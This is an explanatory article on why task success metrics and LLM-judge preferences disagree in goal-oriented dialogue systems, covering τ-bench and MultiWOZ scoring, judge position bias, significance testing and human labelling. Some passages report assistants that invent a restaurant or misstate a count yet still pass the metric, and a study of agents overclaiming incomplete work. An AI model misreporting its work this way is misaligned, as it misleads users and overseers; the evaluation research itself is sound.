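# When task success and judged preference disagree in goal-oriented dialogue systems, and which to trust

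## How task success and judged preference are measured

A goal-oriented, or task-oriented, dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to complete a definite task, such as booking a hotel, changing a flight or returning an order. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, contrast these systems with conversational agents, which have no task to complete and whose designers usually want long conversations. The ideal task-oriented dialogue reaches the user's goal in as few exchanges as possible. Because the goal is definite, a developer can write a program that checks whether a dialogue reached it. This check is called a success metric, and it usually scores each dialogue 1 or 0. Many developers now also use an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted to read dialogues and rate them, pass or fail them, or choose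 between them.

Suppose a travel company must choose between two assistants for booking hotels. Assistant A asks for the dates, names a hotel, books it and stops. Assistant B is warmer. It thanks the customer, remarks that the hotel suits a weekend away, and asks at the end whether it can help with anything else. The company runs both on the same 200 booking tasks, and each completes 156 of them, or 78%. An LLM judge then compares the two dialogues for each task and prefers B's 130 times, a win rate of 65%.

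### Running a dialogue

Measuring task success or judged preference requires dialogues. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, shows how developers produce these dialogues without customers. Its database holds the users, products, orders and reservations. The assistant can access the database only through tools, which are small functions that read from it or write to it, and the data change only when the assistant calls a tool that writes.

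A policy document sets out the service rules, which are the conditions under which the assistant may or may not act. The software enforces some of these rules. For example, a call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. The assistant has to apply others itself, such as by working out from the airline's rules how many checked bags a passenger must pay for.

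A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. Its written instructions, which the assistant never sees, state who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. In the hotel case, the instructions might describe someone who wants a moderately priced hotel in the centre with parking, for two nights from Friday, and needs the hotel's postcode and phone number. The simulated user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user signals that it has finished, and then scoring begins.

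Simulated users also make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor that adds telephone support, reports a 40% error rate for the retail simulator, with 12% critical errors. The rates were 16% and 6% in the new telephone domain, where the simulated customer operates a mock phone and so has less room to improvise. Simulator errors may therefore have caused some of the 44 task failures recorded for each hotel assistant.

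Dialogue systems can also be tested with real people. Deriu and colleagues distinguish laboratory studies, studies with paid crowd workers, and field tests, such as one in Pittsburgh that redirected evening calls about bus times to the competing systems. Testing with people costs more than using simulated users, and a supervised volunteer given a made-up task may not behave like a real customer either.

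### Success metrics

Much of the older research used MultiWOZ, a dataset of about 10,000 written dialogues in which one person played the customer and another the system. Its two success metrics are Inform and Success, which Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) set out in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*. For every domain in the customer's goal (hotel, train, restaurant and so on), a script checks two conditions:

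- the last hotel, train or restaurant that the system offered satisfies the customer's constraints;
- the system mentioned every item of information that the customer's goal required.

Inform is the share of dialogues that meet the first condition throughout, and Success is the share that meet both. If an assistant offers a moderately priced central hotel with parking and gives the postcode but omits the requested phone number, the dialogue counts towards Inform but not Success. If the last hotel offered has no parking, the dialogue counts towards neither, even if the assistant gives both the postcode and the phone number.

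Before the script runs, researchers replace actual names and numbers with placeholders, so that a sentence about a particular hotel becomes one about "[name]" at "[address]". Where a name placeholder appears, the script queries the database with the constraints that the system has recorded so far and treats a hotel from the results as the one offered. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles of placeholder among 13 published systems. They also found that scripts handled multiple matching hotels differently. Some picked one at random, while others accepted any overlap between the hotels found and the right ones. After rescoring all 13 systems with a single implementation, they concluded that the published scores could not be compared directly, so two systems reported at 78% are tied only if the same script produced both scores.

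Success scores also depend on how the dialogue is produced. The traditional MultiWOZ test feeds a system the stored human conversation and scores the reply it generates at each turn, so the system's earlier replies don't affect later turns. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) compared this with live conversation with a simulated user, and found that the same system scored 85.40% Success on the stored dialogues and 91.00% in live ones.

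τ-bench scores live dialogues only, with a reward that is the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the database after the dialogue is identical to the correct result stored for that task, and 0 otherwise. This comparison is called final-state scoring. r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contain all the information the task requires. Since the two are multiplied, r is 1 only when both are 1. In one retail task from Yao and colleagues, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one is possible, she wants the option that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The assistant gets r = 1 if its only write to the database is the return of that bottle to the right credit card and its messages include both "54.04" and "41.64". An assistant that processes the return correctly but quotes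 only one figure scores 0, the same as an assistant that does nothing.

This only works if each task has a single correct outcome. The benchmark's developers rewrote the customer's instruction after trial runs until they were confident it was unambiguous, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times as a check. The score is designed to depend only on the outcome, so the order of the customer's requests and the tone of the assistant's answers don't affect it. A tie between A and B on such a metric therefore gives no information about how their manner compares.

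A score of r = 1 also does not guarantee that the assistant followed the rules. Yao and colleagues call it possibly necessary but not sufficient for a good dialogue, since an assistant might issue a return without the explicit confirmation the rules require and still leave the database in the right state. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, has an LLM judge score policy compliance and records the score, but gives it zero weight in the final result. τ²-bench allows other checks, such as whether particular actions took place and whether the conversation fits a plain-language description, and each task specifies which checks apply. Task designers also make errors. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some τ-bench tasks remained unsolvable or ambiguous even after revision.

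Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed on the same task. Yao and colleagues report both the plain success rate and pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. Suppose system A always succeeds on 78% of the tasks and never on the rest, while system B succeeds 78% of the time on every task. Both have a success rate of 78%, but A's pass^2 is 78% and B's is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%.

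### LLM judges

A rating judge reads one dialogue and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which describes the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to reason step by step before giving a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can also rate single turns. In *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores every reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, agrees with what the database returned, and follows the rules.

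A pass-or-fail judge gives a verdict instead of a score. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used one on 2,160 customer-service dialogues. The model judged each transcript twice, giving a reason with each verdict, and a split decision counted as a pass. Such verdicts resemble a success metric closely enough that they can be used as one. *MAC* (2025) reports a Success rate on MultiWOZ, but an LLM judge decides whether each dialogue met the customer's requirements. Readers who see that two systems tie on "success" should therefore check how success was measured.

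The judge in the hotel case chooses between two dialogues with the same goal, a method called pairwise judging. Its choices over many pairs give a win rate. Acikgoz and colleagues also let the judge answer "Equal" and convert the results into ratings under the Elo system used in chess, where an unexpected win changes a rating more than an expected one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions listwise judging, in which the judge compares more than two candidates at once.

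The form of the judgment affects how large a difference looks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of competing answers. When the model scored answers separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 distinct values and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. When it compared answers directly, it almost always picked one, although the prompt allowed a tie. Direct comparison recovered information that the coarse scores had lost, so it worked better in that test. But a win rate measures only how often the judge prefers one system to another, not by how much. A 65% win rate could come from pairs of dialogues that a judge would rate 8 each.

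What the judge reads is a design decision, and developers make it differently. Im set out what each evaluator in the study had to go on:

| Evaluator | What it reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | The database after the dialogue, the stored correct result and the required actions | How the dialogue reached that result |
| LLM judge | The transcript and the log of tool calls | The correct result and the service rules |
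| LLM judge with rules | The same, plus the service rules | The correct result |
| Human reviewers | The rules, the transcript, and the tool calls that changed data | The correct result |

In the judge's copy, the software also cut each tool result at 600 characters and removed the middle of very long transcripts. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives its judge more information: the customer's goal, the success criteria, the rules, the list of tools, the full conversation and, where available, evidence from a rule-based checker about which tools the assistant used.

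These choices change the verdicts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reprints the reasons GPT-6 Sol gave for rejecting τ-bench dialogues with a reward of 1. In one dialogue, the assistant identified the customer, obtained confirmation and made all three database changes correctly, but it repeatedly sent a message and a tool call in the same turn, which the policy forbids. Whether that should count as failure depends on why the rule exists, but the reward could not detect the violation either way.

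A judge's prompt always leaves out some relevant information. Benchmarks store the correct result, but live services usually don't have one to give the judge, which is a large part of why companies use judges. The transcript also doesn't show whether the hotel honoured the booking, or what the customer thought of the conversation but didn't say.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, Im's judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of dialogues but agreed with final-state scoring on 56.2%.

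Acikgoz and colleagues tested their judge's reliability and validity. For reliability, they ran GPT-4o five times on identical replies, and the scores barely changed. For validity, nine annotators rated 90 simulated dialogues, and the researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement with the annotators was 0.57 for the judge and 0.41 for the traditional success metrics. This is decent evidence that the judge can stand in for careful readers, but weaker evidence against the success metrics, because the annotators rated coherence, factual consistency and rule-following. The judge used the same three scales, but Success and the τ-bench reward were never meant to cover them. The annotators also had graduate-level backgrounds in computer science and were judging dialogues in which they had not been the customer.

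Repeating the same prompt is also a weak test of reliability. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that small changes to a prompt can alter an LLM's evaluation, as can the order in which it reads the candidates. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues that raises doubts about validity. When LLMs scored texts for fluency, their scores correlated more closely with human ratings of coherence than with human ratings of fluency, and a more detailed definition of fluency in the prompt did not fix the problem. An LLM prompted to rate helpfulness may likewise be scoring a related quality.

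### Satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency

Judging whether a measure is valid requires saying what it should measure, which dialogue system researchers often have not done. Braggaar and colleagues searched four databases in December 2021 and reviewed 122 studies, which set out to evaluate 109 distinct properties. Few studies defined the property they were evaluating, and some used the same name for different things. The four most common properties were satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency.

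Satisfaction is whether users are content with the system or the conversation, and in some definitions with the outcome too. The studies measured it only by asking people, almost always with a survey. Correctness is whether what the system says is accurate, and researchers often compute it automatically by comparing output with known answers. Efficiency is reaching the goal with little effort, usually measured in turns or time. This idea draws heavily on PARADISE, a 1997 framework that relates such measures to user satisfaction. The review also cites a 1996 finding that perceived waiting time predicts satisfaction better than actual waiting time does. Quality is the vaguest of the four. One study defined it as a combination of fluency, consistency and lack of repetition, and another used the term for roughly what others call correctness.

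The hotel assistants can differ on each of these independently. A is probably more efficient, since it uses fewer words. They may be equally correct. B may leave customers more satisfied, or it may irritate those who wanted to finish in thirty seconds. A judge asked which dialogue is "better" has to combine all of this into one answer without being told how much weight to give each part. The review covers research from before LLM judges became common, so it doesn't show how developers define their terms today, but a prompt that asks for the better dialogue has the same problem the review describes.

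Some of these qualities may not be visible in a transcript. In *Measure only what is measurable*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) object that researchers try to predict users' opinions from conversations without first checking whether the conversations contain the necessary clues. They propose "conversation requirements" for evaluation metrics, like the system requirements for software. A full written dialogue is enough to determine fluency and task success. Satisfaction, attitude to the company and willingness to return need richer conversations. How rich a conversation is depends on factors such as whether customers type or press buttons, how long their answers are and how many turns the dialogue lasts. When a conversation doesn't contain enough information, they recommend other methods, such as a questionnaire.

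This position paper gives no thresholds, and it cites a study which found that wording in chatbot conversations can predict how engaged users say they are, so logs do contain some signal. Its basic point still applies to the hotel case. A customer who types "Friday", "two nights" and "yes please" has revealed almost nothing about how the exchange felt. Braggaar and colleagues give a similar invented example, in which a customer wants to return some shoes. The chatbot first asks the customer to rephrase the request, then understands it but cannot handle returns, and hands over to a human employee. The customer stays polite, and a reader of the log could easily mistake that for contentment. An LLM judge given such a log will still produce a preference, because the prompt requires one. That preference describes the judge's assessment of the assistant's messages, not user satisfaction, which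 the customer would have to report and the travel company has not asked about.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

The tie in task success, the judged preference, or both may be due to chance. A test of 200 tasks can miss a true difference of a few percentage points in success, and another run with the same assistants might give 150 successes against 162.

The success metric may not measure something that matters. For example, the service rules may require the system to ask the user for confirmation before booking. If the system does this in dialogue B but books straight away in dialogue A, both dialogues score 1 because the final database is the same, and the judge's preference for B reflects a real failing in A.

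The judge may be biased towards longer or warmer text, regardless of what the text achieves. B would then win its 130 comparisons even if customers were indifferent to the warmth or disliked it.

The assistants may instead be equally good at booking hotels, while B is better at something else customers care about, such as courtesy or clarity. Neither score would then be wrong. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the judge might overrate warmth in general and still be right that A skips confirmations, in which case the 65% reflects both a fault in the judge and a fault in A.

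## Checking that the tie and the preference are real

Suppose the travel company repeats its test with 300 new booking tasks. Each assistant completes 255 of them, or 85%. The judge sees each pair of dialogues once, with the two dialogues in random order. It prefers B's dialogue 180 times and A's 105 times, and calls 15 pairs a tie. Chance could account for either result, and the company needs a different statistical test for each.

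### Why an equal score does not show equal success

A significance test on 85% against 85% will find no significant difference. That means only that the data are compatible with a true difference of zero. They are also compatible with many other differences, and a confidence interval gives the range. If the 600 dialogues are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 300) ≈ 0.029

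and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side of zero, or about ±5.7 percentage points. B could really complete five fewer bookings in every hundred than A. For a company with 10,000 booking requests a month, that would mean 500 extra failures. The interval for the company's first test, with 200 tasks and a success rate of 78%, was wider still at ±8.1 points.

Equivalence testing assumes that the systems differ unless the data show otherwise. The company first sets a margin, the largest difference it would ignore, say 3 points. It has to do this before it sees the results, or it could pick a margin that the data satisfy. It then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is 3 points or more in either direction. Rejecting this hypothesis takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. For the 300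 tasks that interval is ±4.8 points, so the company has not shown that the assistants are equivalent. With fewer than about 770 dialogues per system, the interval would be too wide even if the two success rates were exactly tied.

To have an 80% chance of passing the test when the systems truly are equal, the company needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 2,400

independent dialogues per system. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 1.282 from the 80% power, since the observed difference can miss on either side. The number is sensitive to the assumptions. A margin of 5 points would need only about 870 dialogues per system, while a true difference of one point would push the requirement for the 3-point margin up to about 3,900.

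Running both systems on the same goals reduces the number of dialogues needed, because a goal that both complete or both fail doesn't show which is better. Suppose both assistants complete 237 of the 300 goals, neither completes 27, only A completes 18 and only B completes another 18. The standard error then depends on the 36 goals where the outcomes differ, and is √36 / 300, or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval shrinks from ±5.7 to ±3.9 points, and the equivalence test needs about 1,140 goals instead of 2,400 dialogues per system. The reduction depends on how often the outcomes differ. Here they differ on 12% of goals, but if success on one system were unrelated to success on the other, they would differ on 25.5% and pairing would give no reduction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel the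 noise that the systems share. Some noise remains because a simulated user may word the same request differently, or make a mistake, in only one of the two dialogues.

### Testing the preference

If the judge had no real preference, its 285 decided pairs would split roughly evenly. The usual test divides the gap between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (180 − 105) / √(180 + 105) ≈ 4.4

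Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 tests, so luck is a poor explanation for this preference.

This calculation leaves out the ties, which gives B a win rate of 63.2%. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, count a tie as half a win for each side, which would give 62.5%. Even if all 15 ties went to A, z would still be about 3.5. The two methods give similar win rates here because there are few ties, but they can differ widely when there are many. If B won 40 pairs, A won 20 and the other 240 were ties, B's win rate would be 67% without the ties and 53% with each counted as half, though z would be 2.6 either way. The company should therefore publish the number of wins for A, wins for B and ties along with the win rate.

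The test also assumes that the 300 pairs are independent. They wouldn't be if the company had written 60 tasks and run each five times. A task in which the hotel is full may favour one assistant every time, so repeating it adds little information. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pairs carry as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent ones, and z falls to 2.6. If every run of a task gets the same verdict, there are only 60 independent observations and z is 2.0. The same problem affects success rates.

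Averaging each task's runs before comparing tasks avoids the error. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also avoids it if it resamples whole tasks rather than single dialogues. Repeated runs show how consistent a system is, but they can't replace new tasks. Human ratings can also be clustered by task. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, collected 1,606 pairwise judgments of flight-booking calls, but the calls came from only 40 task instances.

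### Order effects and repeat consistency

Many LLM judges favour whichever candidate they read first, or whichever they read second. Suppose a judge picks the first dialogue regardless of content in 30% of pairs, and prefers B in 65% of the rest. B's win rate would be 75.5% if the judge always read B first and 45.5% if it always read B second. Random order would give 60.5%, which still favours B but understates the 65% preference. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) used random order for 3,000 pairs of hotel and restaurant dialogues per comparison. Random order keeps position from favouring either candidate on average, but it can't show which individual verdicts depended on order.

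To find that out, the company has to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped. Each pair then has one of four results:

- the judge picks the same system both times, which counts as a win for that system;
- it calls a tie both times;
- it calls a tie in one order and picks a system in the other;
- it picks a different system each time, so position decided the verdict.

Han and Kim treat the last three as ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports them separately, which is more informative because two stable "tie" verdicts and a complete reversal mean different things. Two verdicts on one pair still count as one observation in the significance test.

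Suppose that after this step B has 150 wins, A has 84, and 66 pairs are ties or split verdicts. The z is still 4.3, so the preference is not an effect of order.

Repeat consistency needs a separate check, in which the judge reads exactly the same material several times. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three runs with caching turned off, since otherwise the software may return a stored answer. A sample of pairs is enough. Han and Kim repeated 500 of their 4,000 comparisons, which came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' replies. Their results cover several current models:

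| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same verdict in all three runs | System pairs, out of 23, where it failed to recover the human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100.0% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 16 |

Flash-Lite gave the same results when comparisons were repeated in the same order, but swapping the order of the answers changed its result in about one comparison in seven. Norman and colleagues found a more extreme case among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but the answer in one position won about 69% of its comparisons. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, so they advise checking for position bias whenever reliability exceeds 0.95. Opus 5.5 was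 the least sensitive to order, but for eight pairs of systems its verdicts did not settle on the system that human voters preferred (last column of the table).

Other measurements of how often judges' verdicts change with presentation order vary widely. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median was 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot replies, reports a mean of 31.4% across eight judges and a minimum of 24.4%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* found rates from 24% to 53% across four judges that compared summaries and could not call a tie.

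A model's position bias can also vary with the material it judges. Norman and colleagues measured only a slight position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on general chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first in both orders only once. Whole conversations may be harder still to judge. When Züfle and colleagues gave judges pairs of conversations lasting 25 minutes or more, two small models picked the first about 90% of the time. A hotel booking is much shorter, but a pair of full dialogues is still more text than a pair of single replies. The company should measure order effects on its own dialogues rather than rely on a published figure for its judge.

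Even a good judge can have a high rate of reversals. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends on how close the two candidates are in quality, and that the most inconsistent comparisons often matter least for ranking systems. Reversals are expected when two assistants book the same hotel in nearly the same words, but they would be worrying between dialogues that clearly differ.

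Judges tend to repeat pass-or-fail and category verdicts more reliably, as with the 98.2% for Im's judge. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each of 774 agent runs eight times by how honestly the agent had reported incomplete work. All eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. That task has no second candidate, so candidate order cannot affect the verdict.

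### All pairs, or only pairs in which both succeeded

The judge's preference so far covers all 300 pairs, including those in which one or both assistants failed, so it reflects both the assistants' manner and their results. Among the 237 pairs in which both succeeded, the preference mostly reflects manner. But these pairs overrepresent easy goals, which both assistants are more likely to complete.

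Suppose that 200 of the goals are easy and 100 are hard, for instance because no hotel meets all of the customer's requirements and the assistant has to negotiate. The verdicts might divide like this:

| Outcome | Pairs | Hard goals | B preferred | A preferred | Tie or split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 237 | 45 | 135 | 48 | 54 |
| Only one succeeded | 36 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Neither succeeded | 27 | 25 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
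| All pairs | 300 | 100 | 150 | 84 | 66 |

Hard goals make up a third of the test but only 19% of the pairs in which both assistants succeeded. B wins 74% of the decided comparisons when both succeed, against 64% overall. When neither succeeds, the judge prefers A by 18 to 3. Perhaps A states plainly that it has not booked anything and gives the number of the service desk, while B apologises warmly and leaves the customer unsure whether there is a room. That is also a difference in manner, possibly the one that matters most to customers, and the company would miss it if it kept only the pairs in which both succeeded.

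The company could give each remaining hard pair more weight, so that hard goals again make up a third of the total. This corrects the mix of goals, but the failed dialogues are still missing, and the remaining hard goals are only those on which both assistants succeeded. The company would do better to report the rows separately and to classify goals as easy or hard before the test, for example by the number of requirements and whether a matching hotel exists.

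Shoaeinaeini and colleagues instead kept every pair and instructed the judge to ignore task success, which they measured separately. This avoids the selection problem, but it works only to the extent that the judge can follow that instruction.

### How many human labels a judge needs

A z of 4.3 shows that this judge prefers B's dialogues, but it doesn't show that people do. Arawjo warns against running significance tests directly on LLM judges' scores, because this produces too many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. For many measures of agreement, the risk in simulations with numeric scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Even a small, constant bias will become statistically significant with enough dialogues.

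Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't solve this. In Han and Kim's study, 25 verdicts from Haiku 4.5 or Flash-Lite were enough to recover the human preference on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of the pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, though it ran with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed. Adding a second judge helps only partly, because two judges can make the same mistake. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one both got wrong. The company therefore needs some human labels, and how many depends on what it wants to learn from them.

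A few dozen votes can be enough to find out which assistant people prefer. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of human votes and checked how often the samples favoured the same system as the full set. Of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 15 needed only 25 votes to match the full set at least 95% of the time. Another seven needed 50 votes, and the last needed 100. Showing that the preference is statistically significant takes more votes. If people really prefer B 61% of the time, the company needs about 160 labelled pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

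The judge's verdicts can reduce that number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the human ratings as the quantity to estimate and the judge's ratings as extra information. In the simplest version of this approach, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(1 − R²) / n + R² / N

where n is the number of pairs with human labels, N is the number the judge has read, and R² is the share of variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. With N = 300 and an R² of 0.4, about 122 human labels give the same precision as 160 without a judge. With an R² of 0.2 it takes about 143. The company has to estimate R² from a pilot sample, and a small pilot may give a misleading value.

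Arawjo uses a related method, prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's bias on the labelled pairs and subtracts it from the result for all pairs. Suppose the judge gives B a score of 61% across the 300 pairs, with ties counted as half wins. People label 75 of those pairs and give B 52%, while the judge gives B 62% on the same 75. The judge's bias is therefore 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 61 − 10 = 51%, which leaves almost no preference for B. Arawjo's software will not run with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation between judge and human scores of at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

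Deciding whether a judge is good enough, or which of several is best, is harder than correcting one judge's result. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), a machine-written digest of a paper with the same title, reports that when human labels overlapped on only 5% of items, the decision to deploy a judge was wrong 25% of the time and the choice of the best of ten judges was wrong 65% of the time. It recommends about 25% overlap, or more for a borderline judge, with the labels deliberately spread across informative groups of items. For the 300 hotel pairs, that would be 75 labels, with hard goals and failed dialogues well represented. The percentages may not carry over to much larger or smaller tests, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels.

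Several people should label each pair, because people disagree too. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, examined some of the few datasets that keep several individual ratings for each item and found that even these had too few ratings. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues checked their judges on 175 pairs of dialogues. Human annotators agreed with the judges 59.0% of the time and with one another 47.4% of the time. Excluding ties raised these figures to 76.3% and 65.1%. Since the annotators agreed even less with one another, their disagreement with the judges doesn't mean the judges are bad.

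Agreement figures also need a baseline. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% raw agreement on one benchmark had a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of only about 0.48. Chance doesn't explain the whole gap, because if raters would agree by chance a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest. A simple rule can also serve as a baseline. On the flight-booking calls in the study by Züfle and colleagues, always choosing the shorter call matched the human majority on task success 65.0% of the time. None of the judges, all fairly small models, did better, while human raters reached 84.2%.

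Finally, the number of labels matters less if the wrong people supply them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did, so the two groups seem to have valued different things. If the travel company's own dialogue designers label the 75 pairs, the result may show only that the judge shares their taste.

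## Checking what the success metric misses

Both hotel assistants scored 1 on 237 of the 300 tasks, and the judge preferred B's dialogue in 135 of those pairs and A's in 48. Before attributing that preference to manner, the company has to check whether the two assistants really did equally well on those tasks. A dialogue can score 1 even if the assistant invented a restaurant, gave a wrong figure or broke a service rule. Some dialogues that scored 0 may have been fine.

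### Errors that leave the score at 1

Acikgoz and colleagues show a MultiWOZ conversation in which the customer wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of Cambridge or, failing that, a European one. The database returns no Caribbean restaurants, but the assistant says it has found one and offers to book a table. The customer then asks about European food, the database returns three restaurants, and the dialogue receives perfect Inform and Success scores.

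The invented restaurant didn't affect the score because the script runs once, after the dialogue ends, and checks only the last restaurant offered. Placeholders make this kind of error even harder to detect. The assistant falsely offered "[NAME]", but a true offer would have looked the same after the researchers removed the names. If a hotel assistant gives the wrong hotel's name in an otherwise correct sentence, replacing the name with a placeholder removes the mistake before scoring begins.

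The example also relies on an unusual customer. Someone offered what they asked for would normally accept it, and would then try to book a table at a restaurant that doesn't exist.

The other example comes from τ-bench, which keeps the real text. A customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to return three items and to know how many T-shirt options the shop has. The correct answer is 10. The assistant says there are 12 and prints a numbered list of ten. The benchmark only searches the assistant's messages for the string "10", which appears as the number of the last list item. The dialogue gets the full reward of 1.

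The LLM judge gave both replies low marks, averaging 1.33 out of 5 for the restaurant and 3.00 for the T-shirts. Its reasons are less dependable than its scores. In explaining the T-shirt marks, it wrote in one place that the assistant listed 10 shirts and in another that the database contains 11. A low score from such a judge is a good reason to check the database result, but can't replace that check.

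All-or-nothing scoring also hides differences among failures. Acikgoz and colleagues point out that a restaurant in the right area with the wrong cuisine counts the same as a different kind of venue in a different part of town. The two hotel assistants each failed 45 tasks, so they would tie even if A mostly left out phone numbers and B mostly booked the wrong dates.

In the study described earlier, of 490 turns in 90 dialogues, the judge agreed with human annotators more closely than the traditional metrics did (AC1 of 0.57 against 0.41). The annotators agreed with one another at 0.56 in a preliminary round, so the judge did about as well as another person would have. Rating the same three qualities as the annotators probably helped the judge, but that doesn't fully explain its result, because LMUnit, an existing LLM-based evaluator, reached only 0.44 when given test questions about those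 qualities. The researchers wrote those questions themselves, though, and may not have got the best out of a rival method.

A more serious limit is that few of the dialogues were bad. In the preliminary round, nearly 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5. AC1 handles lopsided ratings better than older statistics do, but it can't make up for a shortage of bad dialogues. The study therefore mainly supports the claim that the judge can assess decent conversations, and gives much less evidence that it would catch most of the invented restaurants.

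The same paper ranks models by having the judge compare whole dialogues, but its text and table report different results. In the text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an Elo rating of 1514.42 from 600 comparisons, and Mistral-Large is second. In the table, Claude has a rating of 1279.66 from 1,488 comparisons, GPT-4o is second, and Mistral-Large is fourth. Because the comparison counts differ, the figures probably come from different runs. Claude ranks first in both, but the order below it is not reliable enough to cite.

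### Good dialogues that score 0

Success metrics also fail dialogues that a careful reader would pass. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review runs of several benchmarks. The experts rejected 11 of the official verdicts on 112 τ²-bench runs, and eight of those 11 were false fails. In one task, the customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306. The assistant correctly answers $708 and makes every required change to the database, but the dialogue scores 0 because the stored answer, $1,628, includes the cancelled flights.

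Errors in the stored result can also cause failed conversations to pass. In another of their cases, a customer asks to return two orders, and the assistant transfers the conversation to a human without processing either. The final state stored as correct for this task was an unchanged database, so an assistant that did nothing passed.

A fault in the grading software can affect one system far more than another, whereas a mistake in one task affects every system that attempts it and so may not change a comparison much. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a grading fault on HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes results and run records for many agents. HAL tested nine language models on the τ-bench airline tasks inside two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. The "Tool-Calling" scaffold was written for this benchmark,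 while "Generalist" was meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling.

Most of that gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench's grader computes the reward only when a dialogue formally ends, which happens when the assistant uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated user replies with a stop marker. Generalist usually sent one closing message and exited, so the simulated user often never sent the marker, the grader never ran, and the software recorded a 0. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's dialogues but only 51% of Generalist's.

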